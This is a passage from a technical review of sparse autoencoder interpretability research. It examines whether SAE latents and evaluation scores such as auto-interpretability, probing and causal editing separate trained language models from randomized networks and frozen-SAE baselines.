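In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents. For comparison, they randomly shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices and trained an SAE on the shuffled network.

Many of the shuffled network's latents each fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognizable context, such as computer code, and the researchers could not sensibly describe these latents. The researchers concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

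By contrast, the shuffled network's latents had the higher median automated score. To produce these scores, the language model Claude 2 described each latent and then predicted its activity from the description. Some of the shuffled network's latents fired on one token and almost nothing else, even when only weakly active, so they were trivial to describe. The rest scored about as badly as individual neurons, and worse than the trained network's latents that responded to several tokens.

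Scoring by hand favoured the trained network, but the scoring rules partly guaranteed this. Up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether a latent makes sensible next tokens more likely, which latents from a shuffled network cannot do. When Claude 2 judged which tokens a latent would promote, its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.50, which is chance, for the shuffled one. The 0.74 is informative even without the comparison, because the SAE learns only from the activations, not from the weights through which a latent affects the output. A sensible effect on the output must therefore come from the network.

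Samuel Marks, Aaron Mueller and David Bau ran a similar test on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. After they randomized its weights, most latents were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones fired on a single token, such as "man". When they randomized everything except the embeddings, the vectors with which the network first represents each token, some latents fired on a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". Trained embeddings can therefore give an SAE meaningful groups of words even if every later layer is random.

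Marks and his colleagues also compared dictionaries by matching each direction in one to the closest direction in the other and averaging the similarities. Two SAEs fitted to the same trained network with different seeds scored above 0.95, though later studies found much less agreement between larger SAEs. An SAE fitted to the trained network and one fitted to the random network scored below about 0.3.

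That low figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Changing the weights changes the direction that represents each input pattern, as the arbitrary layer did with the rows and columns of the two-by-two image. Two dictionaries could therefore have latents that fire on exactly the same tokens but point in unrelated directions. Testing whether training changed what the latents respond to requires comparing when they are active.

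### Pythia models of many sizes

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* when they revised it for a 2026 conference. The new title is more accurate because their main result is about the scores researchers use to judge SAEs.

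Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at many layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. They used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights of the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
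| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | The model's own embeddings before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

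In the three random versions, a token such as "security" has the same embedding wherever it occurs. In the control it gets a different vector every time, so the activations contain no information about the words in the text.

To score the latents, Heap and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. They then gave the model passages with some tokens highlighted and had it predict from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct highlight above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

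The random networks generally scored close to the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. Scores rose with model size for every version except the control. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version's scores dropped in the later layers. A second way of scoring the descriptions gave similar results.

The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well, and often did much worse on the control. The re-randomized networks resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did, especially in the total activity of the latents. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomizing preserves the size of the trained weights. A baseline with weights of a different size could therefore make training seem more important than it is.

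Researchers often measure how much worse a model's predictions get when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A random network predicts text very badly with either, so this measure is meaningful only for the trained network and can't be used to compare the two.

Heap and colleagues repeated parts of the study with ten times as much text, with dictionaries of other sizes and with 16 active latents, and found the same pattern. They also trained deliberately poor SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same. SAEs trained on only 1 million tokens scored much worse in later layers, so the score does detect some failures. But a good average score is weak evidence that an SAE is accurate or that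 the network has learned anything.

Two different sets of latents can have the same average score. Suppose descriptions of single-token latents score 0.9, descriptions of more complex latents score 0.7, and descriptions of latents with no pattern score 0.5. A trained network with equal numbers of single-token and complex latents averages 0.8. So does a random network in which three quarters of the latents respond to single tokens and the rest have no pattern. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* also accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method. This is a good explanation, and it fits the two groups of latents that Bricken's team had found in the shuffled network.

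### One token or many

Heap and colleagues published a few example latents, and those from random networks show that descriptions can mislead. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model at step 0, one latent's description began with "nouns denoting people who train others". Its top examples were about trainers at a tennis club, simulators called task trainers, and Asics trainers, which are shoes. The latent was almost equally active in all three, so it responded to the token whatever its meaning. Another did the same with "papers", firing whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents.

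To measure this for many latents, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token type $t$ in its top examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits. One with 90% of its activity on one token and 10% on another has about 0.47 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits.

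Entropy rose with depth in the trained networks, but in the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise. This is the clearest difference in the study, and it fits the idea that trained layers gradually combine tokens into broader concepts.

High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents a concept, because the control's latents fired on tokens at random and had consistently high entropy. Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against the auto-interpretability score for individual latents in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the less accurate its description was. The trained network also had some latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for something the network learned, but they can't be seen in the average score.

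*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar rise with depth in a model trained on medical records. At layer 0, 45.7% of latents responded to a single type of token. By layer 6, the average latent responded to 29.9 types. The share of latents that stayed within one broad category, such as laboratory tests or medications, fell from 85.3% at layer 0 to 4.4% at layer 6. Because these figures come from a trained model, only Heap and colleagues' comparison connects the rise to training.

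Tracking latents during training can also separate the two kinds. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a series of SAEs on successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, initializing each SAE with the previous one's weights. Latents for single tokens were present before the model had learned anything, while latents for concepts, such as one that fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()", appeared gradually.

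They also measured this without relying on descriptions. For each latent in the final model, they took the 25 places in the text where it was most active. Then, in the earlier versions, they compared the similarity among activation vectors at those places with the similarity among vectors from random places. The similarity was high from the start for single-token latents, but usually started low and rose for concept latents.

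Xu and colleagues chose the places by looking at the final model, so we would expect some rise in similarity anyway. But they chose the places for single-token latents in the same way, and those were already similar in the untrained model. This is good evidence that the network groups occurrences of the same word from the beginning but has to learn to group different words by concept.

### Why a random network keeps sparse structure

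A language model's input is already a very sparse code, because each position contains exactly one token from the vocabulary. A random embedding maps each token to its own direction. Since the residual stream is a running sum, that direction remains part of the activation in later layers, even when random layers add to it. An SAE can therefore learn one latent per token. In the control, a token has no fixed direction, so an SAE cannot learn a latent for it.

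Trained networks also keep much of this structure. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared activation vectors from ordinary text with those that single tokens produce. At all layers of the models it examined, the vectors from ordinary text were very similar to those of some single token, often the one the model had just read. Of the latents it tested, 76% responded to at least one token on its own.

Heap and colleagues used a small model to examine what random layers do to sparse inputs. They drew three values $z$ from a distribution in which most values are small and a few are huge. Half are below 1, but one in a hundred exceeds 99. A random matrix $D$ combined the three values into two dimensions, which gives the superposed input

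$$x=Dz+\text{noise}.$$

A point far from the centre usually has one of its three values much larger than the others, so the points form three arms, one for each value. Multiplying the input by another matrix changes the directions of the arms but not the sparse values, as with the photographs that Coulter and colleagues compressed.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed 10,000 points through a random two-layer network with ReLU units. The output still had visible arms, with fewer points between them than in the input. The random network seemed to make the data look sparser than they were.

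A small example shows how ReLU can do this. Take a layer with two units,

$$r(x_1,x_2)=\big(\max(x_1-x_2,\,0),\ \max(x_2,\,0)\big),$$

and two input features with directions (1, 0) and (1, 2). If their strengths are $a$ and $b$, the input is $(a+b,\,2b)$ and the output is

$$\big(\max(a-b,\,0),\ 2b\big).$$

The first feature alone gives $(a,0)$ and the second alone gives $(0,2b)$, so each feature still has its own line. But when both are active and the first is no stronger than the second, the output is $(0,2b)$, as if the first feature were absent. An SAE then needs one latent where the input needed two, so the code is sparser because the layer has lost information.

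A random network can thus preserve sparse structure from its input or create its own. Heap and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in a larger simulation, with inputs built from 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. They compared these inputs with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation, which has no sparse structure, and measured how well an SAE could reconstruct each dataset with a given amount of activity.

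Before the data passed through the random network, the SAEs reconstructed the superposed data with much less activity than the noise. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, and the outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs. Word embeddings also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network. A random layer can make even noise easier to reconstruct sparsely, so a good sparse reconstruction is poor evidence that a network stores many features in superposition.

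Heap and colleagues do not decide which effect matters more in the Pythia models. Preservation seems to explain the auto-interpretability scores better. Sparse structure that a network creates from noise has no connection to the words in the text, so a language model could not describe it. The control's near-chance scores support this, but the control used trained layers, so it did not test what random layers produce from noise. Sparsity that the random layers create may still contribute to the reconstruction results.

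### Chess and Othello

Random networks do much worse on tests that require more than recognizing tokens. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on chess games and the other on Othello games. The models' input was only lists of moves, so they had to compute which piece was on a square from the moves so far.

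Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations after the sixth of eight layers and compared the latents with the true positions. They used two measures:

- Coverage takes every possible fact about a square, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the latent that detects it best. It is the average of the resulting F1 scores.
- Board reconstruction uses only latents that were right at least 95% of the time about some fact in a first set of 1,000 games. It measures how well these latents recover the whole board in another 1,000 games.

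The table shows the best result for each method, including simple classifiers that the researchers trained with the correct labels.

| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

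The random network's coverage overstates how much its latents detect, because even a latent that is always active, and so detects nothing, has an F1 score above zero. Its score is $2p/(1+p)$ for a fact that is true in a share $p$ of positions. Chess has 768 possible facts of this kind (12 types of piece on 64 squares), and at most 32 are true at once, so an always-active latent would average up to 0.08, not far below the random network's 0.11. Othello has only 128 such facts, and up to 64 can be true at once, which may explain why the random network's coverage was higher there.

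These results are compatible with those on Pythia because the tests measure different things. An auto-interpretability score is high for any latent that is easy to describe, including one for a single move. Karvonen and colleagues tested for facts about the board that they had chosen in advance, and most of these depend on several moves. A latent for the latest move gives little information about the rest of the board, so a random network that only preserves the moves scores poorly.

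The board-game test is better at detecting what a network has learned, but it is hard to apply to ordinary language because nobody has a complete list of the facts that a language model should work out from a text. Like any test based on a list made in advance, it also misses learned features that the researchers did not include.

### Connections between latents

Training also affects how latents in one place depend on latents in another. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the input of a feed-forward layer and another on its output. They then calculated

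$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial s_i^{\text{out}}}{\partial s_j^{\text{in}}},$$

which measures how much output latent $i$ changes when input latent $j$ changes slightly. With 32 latents active on each side, there are 1,024 such numbers for every token. If most of them are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents, and a researcher has a better chance of understanding what the layer does.

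In Pythia-410M, fewer of these numbers were large in the trained network than in a randomized one. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs but much larger when Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the size of $J_{ij}$ to the SAEs' training. They used the same penalty for both networks, so the penalty alone cannot explain the difference.

The extra penalty barely changed the auto-interpretability scores in the trained network. Latents that are easy to describe can therefore have simple or complicated connections, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Farnik and colleagues call the comparison with random networks preliminary. It shows that training makes the layer's computation simpler to express in terms of latents, but it does not identify which latents the network learned.

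### What the comparison can show

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of human brain activity. It too uses random networks to test whether training adds anything beyond the architecture, the tokenizer and the statistical fit. For SAEs, comparing trained and random networks doesn't isolate what the SAE itself contributes. Korznikov and colleagues test that by randomizing parts of the SAE instead.

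The comparison is fair only if researchers tune the SAEs for both networks with equal care. *InterPLM* (2024) shuffled the weights of a protein model, trained SAEs on the shuffled model with six settings per layer, and selected among them as it did for the trained model. Without this step, the trained network could do better just because researchers had tuned its SAE more carefully.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making the comparison a formal significance test. Researchers would randomize the network $B$ times, repeat the whole analysis on each version, and calculate

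$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

With one random network, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random networks, each with its own SAE, which requires a lot of compute for a large model. A small p-value would show that the score depends on training, but not that the latents are model features, because training can also produce by-products that no later layer uses, such as the unused variation among ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$.

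A large value is just as easy to misread. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

A latent may be a model feature even if it has an exact counterpart in a random network. Predicting the next word requires information about the current one, so we would expect a trained network to use the token information that a random network only passes on. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 3.9 million latents from six trained models. Switching off single-token latents significantly lowered the models' output scores in many of its tests. Discarding every latent that also appears in a random network would therefore remove some that the trained models depend on.

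The same may be true of broader concepts, such as legal language. If a random network also has a latent for legal language, such a latent can arise without learning. The trained network may still use its own latent to predict the next word, and researchers have to intervene on that network to find out whether it does.

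## Which tests separate learned features from random ones

Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs with parts frozen at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on the same language model. The result holds only for some scores and some of the frozen SAEs.

### Freezing part of the SAE

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 73,728 latents, and 500 million tokens of web text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated them on layer 19 and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Alongside each ordinary SAE, they trained three restricted versions with the same data and settings:

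- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent writes a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If a training step moves a direction too far, the procedure moves it back to the limit.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's templates stay random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

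After 5% of its training, one ordinary SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that SAEs get good scores mainly by making small adjustments to random directions, and they used the soft-frozen version to test this.

The frozen decoder's random directions came from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. This favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, so even the random baseline contains some information about the model. With directions drawn uniformly, a BatchTopK SAE explained 43% of the variance instead of 57%.

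### What the four scores measure

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations:

$$EV=1-\frac{\langle\|x-\hat x\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|x-\langle x\rangle\|^2\rangle}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation.

For the auto-interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 200 randomly chosen latents, based on up to 15 of the texts that activated it most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent. Half of them did. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

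The average score over latents can be high even when most of the latents active on a typical token score poorly, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in March 2025. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents that score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 10,000, plus 100 latents that score 0.5 and are each active on half of all tokens. The plain average is almost 0.9. But a typical token activates one latent of the first kind and 50 of the second, so the average over active latents is about 0.51. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

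Sparse probing measures whether a single latent can identify a concept, such as a profession, a language or the topic of a news story. The researchers choose the latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then fit a simple classifier to it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Because they choose from 73,728 latents for each concept, some latent may do fairly well by chance.

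To test causal editing, Korznikov and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark, which measures whether an edit can change one fact about something without changing others. To change the country of Paris, the researchers run the model on text about Paris and on text about Tokyo, and encode both cities' activations with the SAE. A trained mask selects which latents in the Paris activation take their values from Tokyo. The SAE decodes the mixture, and the model continues its run from the decoded activation. The edit succeeds if the model's output now puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

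The RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the other facts unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores about 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so it averages about 0.5. Replacing all the information about Paris with information about Tokyo also averages about 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means that the SAE offers no selective control.

### Which baselines reach which scores

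The paper's abstract compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for auto-interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder and the score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, so no single baseline achieved all three. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12, with 160 active latents.

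| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance clearly separates the trained SAE from the two fully frozen ones. The result was similar for JumpReLU SAEs, where the SAE with a frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the trained SAE explained 0.85.

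Editing also separates the trained SAE from the frozen decoder on this layer. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above. But on layer 19, every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, and on Llama-3-8B the trained SAEs reached only 0.53. The versions score alike in these cases because none of them gives much selective control, so their similar scores are weak evidence about whether random directions are as good as learned ones.

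Probing with one latent is the weakest of the four tests. SAEs with a frozen decoder kept most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and with JumpReLU SAEs the two were practically equal (0.70). A frozen decoder can do this well because probing and auto-interpretability depend only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen.

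The frozen encoder is therefore the better baseline for those two scores. It did worse on both, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability. Some of its latents still had sensible descriptions. Examples from the frozen encoder and the soft-frozen decoder include latents for deadlines and future events, for measurements, and for kindness.

Such latents can arise because the language model is itself trained. If it gives related texts similar activation vectors, a random template will often match a group of related texts. A sensible description can then reflect something the model learned, even though the SAE did not learn the template.

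Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs scored significantly higher than the frozen ones. The trained SAEs did in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. Saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs across all the scores is therefore an overstatement.

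### How much a 37-degree turn allows

The soft-frozen decoder does best of the three on most scores, but it is also the least random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If a latent's starting direction is $s$, training can turn it into

$$d=0.8\,s+0.6\,p,$$

where $p$ is any direction perpendicular to $s$, and all three have length one. In 2,304 dimensions, a given feature is nearly perpendicular to almost every random direction. Training can therefore choose a $p$ close to the feature, which gives the latent a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it.

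Starting from the closest of the 73,728 directions helps a little more. The highest cosine similarity between a fixed target and $m$ random directions in $n$ dimensions is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 73{,}728}{2{,}304}}\approx0.1.$$

Turning a decoder direction 37 degrees towards the target raises their cosine similarity from 0.1 to $0.8\times0.1+0.6\times0.995\approx0.68$. Researchers who compare two SAEs often count latents as the same at a cosine similarity of 0.7, so the soft-frozen decoder can come close to learning a feature by that standard.

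Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction is below $10^{-315}$. This is correct for an arbitrary feature, but the latents might still learn much about it. Their tests with tighter limits suggest that small turns matter a great deal. The table's third column follows from the geometry, and the scores are for BatchTopK SAEs with uniformly random starting directions.

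| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest turn | Best cosine with a given feature | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| No limit | – | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Turning each direction by at most 18 degrees recovers more than half of the explained variance that freezing loses, and most of the editing score. This may be because many latents work together. Suppose ten equally active latents each have a component of 0.31 along the same feature and 0.95 in an unrelated random direction. The feature components add up to 3.1, while the random ones partly cancel and have a combined length of about 3.0. The sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.72 with the feature. With 100 such latents, it would be about 0.96.

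On this account, the soft-frozen SAE learns features but spreads each one over many latents. Korznikov and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that researchers label, steer and edit single latents, so a label on one latent can mislead if only groups of latents represent features. This is a good reply, especially for auto-interpretability. At least 64% of the squared length of every soft-frozen direction comes from its random start, yet the average auto-interpretability score falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. A high score therefore does not show that a latent's direction is accurate.

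If a trained SAE beats a frozen one, the number of latents alone can't explain its score, but the structure it fits could still come from the text rather than from what the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend reading the gap on each score separately rather than treating the baselines as a single pass-or-fail test.

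### Removing dense latents before training

Another way to check for artefacts is to change the activations and retrain the SAE. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) did this for dense latents, defined as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. These are hard to describe and look like a failure of the sparsity rule.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the fitting procedure produced dense latents whatever the data, the new SAE would have had many of them too, but it had very few. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE had many more dense ones. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

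The control makes this good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the activations. The fitting procedure can't be their only source, but the text or the architecture still could be. In the early test on Pythia-70m with random weights, most latents were also active on more than 10% of tokens, so a network doesn't need training to produce dense latents.

The fitting procedure still affects whether the SAE represents this part of the activations with dense latents. A penalty on the number of active latents depends only on their average frequency, so it is the same for two latents that are each active on 10% of tokens as for one active on 20% and one that is never active. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on squared frequencies, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. This removed most of the high-frequency latents with only a small loss in reconstruction.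 Sun and colleagues object to such penalties because some of the latents they remove may carry useful signals. Both can be right, since the same information can be in the activations whether or not the SAE has a dense latent for it.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a variable that can be positive or negative. If the activations vary between −3 and 2 along some direction, one latent handles the positive values and the other the negative ones. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues calculated for each latent

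$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

where $e$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. For an exactly opposite pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. An interpreter who counted every latent as a feature would count each of these variables twice.

### What some dense latents do

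Sun and colleagues also tried to find out what the dense latents represent. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others respond mainly to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, about 20% of the dense latents raise or lower the probability of many tokens that start with the same letter.

The most convincing case involves latents that affect how confident the model is. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix turns the activation vector into a score, or logit, for every token. Some directions have almost no direct effect on these scores. They can still affect them indirectly, because the model divides the vector by a measure of its length before applying the matrix.

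Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and the part that doesn't has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so scaling it to length 1 shrinks the useful part to 3/5 = 0.6. Without the other part, the useful part would have length 1 after scaling. If a length of 1 puts one token 5 logits ahead of its only rival, removing the other part raises the lead from 3 to 5 logits and the token's probability from about 95% to 99%.

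Sun and colleagues found that removing the direction of some latents of this kind changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than doing the same for 50 randomly chosen latents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these directions contain an unusually large share of the activation vector, so removing one is a larger change. In a more informative test, they held the length normalization fixed, and removing the direction then had a much smaller effect on entropy, as the explanation predicts. This is evidence that the trained model uses the direction, largely through its effect on the normalization.

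Sun and colleagues also steered the model with several pairs of opposite latents from the middle layers. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the activations towards one latent or the other, and a language model judged which of the two topics the continuation resembled more. For several pairs, steering reliably shifted the text towards the topic associated with the chosen latent in that context.

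The judge usually couldn't decide when the examples came from other contexts. For the pairs that worked best, it rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear with examples from the same text and 53 to 80% with examples from elsewhere. These latents may track whatever the current topic is, so a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong in most texts. The steering experiment compared steered text with unsteered text, but not with text steered in random directions, so it shows that the SAE's directions can affect the output, but not that they are better than random ones.

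Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents. They also acknowledge that the latents may span the right subspace without matching the variables the model uses. The removal experiment can't show whether they match, because it removes the whole subspace regardless of which directions describe it.

### Reading a latent from the model's weights

The usual description of a latent comes from the texts that activate it, so it may reflect only a regularity in those texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare each latent with the language model's own weights. For a decoder direction $d_i$, they calculate

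$$\ell_i=\mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the model's final normalization. The result has one number for each token, which shows how strongly the latent promotes it. In Gemma-2-9B, the tokens that one latent promotes most include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in each layer of two Gemma models met all three criteria. The exact share means little, because it ranged from about 10% to 50% with stricter or looser cut-offs.

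They then tested the predictions by switching latents off. For each semantic latent, they took the text that activated it most and measured how much switching the latent off changed the logit of its top token. They compared this with the effect of switching off a non-semantic latent active at the same place, with a decoder direction of nearly the same length. Across 16 layers of two models, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and at most 0.13 for the non-semantic ones. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs.

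These differences are large, but the comparison partly guarantees them. Liu and Deng selected the semantic latents because their directions line up with particular tokens, then measured the effect on those same tokens. Each semantic latent was also at its peak activation, while its partner only had to be active, so switching off the partner probably removed less from the activation vector. Liu and Deng also found large differences in the whole distribution of predicted tokens, which addresses the first concern but not the second.

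Liu and Deng also examined attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each attention head compares a query from one token with keys from earlier tokens, which determines which of those tokens it reads. They passed each latent's direction through the next layer's query and key matrices and looked for latents that would concentrate attention on a few other latents. By the median in each layer tested, switching off these latents changed attention at least 43 times as much as switching off matched ones.

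In the Gemma models, the number of such latents rose and fell with a period of two layers. Gemma alternates between layers in which tokens can use information from the whole text and layers in which they can use only nearby tokens. Liu and Deng found no such pattern in Llama, whose layers don't alternate this way. They conclude that the latents inherit properties of the model's architecture.

The match is striking, but it may not depend on the latents. The calculation uses the next layer's query and key matrices, so random directions passed through the same matrices might show the same rhythm. Repeating the calculation with a frozen decoder would be a good way to check. Liu and Deng compare latents from the same trained SAE, so their results can't show how many semantic or attention-related latents a random dictionary would have.

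Evidence from the weights helps address the worry that a latent might track a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. If switching the latent off has the effect that the weights predict, its label describes more than the text. However, the effect could still come from the latent's overlap with the direction that the model uses.

### Editing a computation that researchers already understand

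An edit is easier to interpret if researchers already know what the model should be computing. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used a task for which earlier work had traced the computation in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect which name occurs twice, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

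Three facts about each sentence matter here: which name is repeated, which name is not, and which comes first. Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for every possible value of these facts. For sentences in which Mary is the name to be predicted, the direction is

$$u_{\text{Mary}}=\langle a\mid\text{Mary}\rangle-\langle a\rangle,$$

the average activation for such sentences minus the average for all sentences. To edit the name, a researcher can subtract this direction and add the one for another name. The method uses the correct labels, so it gives a demanding standard for an SAE, which has to find its latents without them.

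Makelov and colleagues then made similar edits by changing SAE latents in the same attention heads. When they used SAEs trained on sentences from this task, some of the SAEs let them control the model about as well as the labelled directions did. SAEs trained on general web text also had interpretable latents for the task.

This is better evidence of model features than a good description, because the edits act on heads that earlier researchers had independently linked to the task. A regularity that the model doesn't use would not give such control. But the most successful SAEs were trained only on sentences whose variation came largely from the names and their order, so there was little else to learn. Makelov and colleagues compared them with a demanding standard, and a comparison with a random dictionary would also be useful. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on layer 12, the frozen decoder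 allowed little selective editing, which suggests that random directions might do badly here too.

Wu and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, tested steering in language models on a wider range of concepts and found that simple methods worked better than SAEs.

### Latents as classifiers

Another way to evaluate an SAE is to test whether it improves on simpler methods at a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this with 113 datasets. In each, a classifier used a language model's activations to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a sentence was grammatical.

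For each question, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers and fitted a classifier to them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, which gives every activation entry a weight. For each dataset, they picked the best method on one set of examples and measured its performance on another, to avoid choosing the winner with hindsight. They did this once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without.

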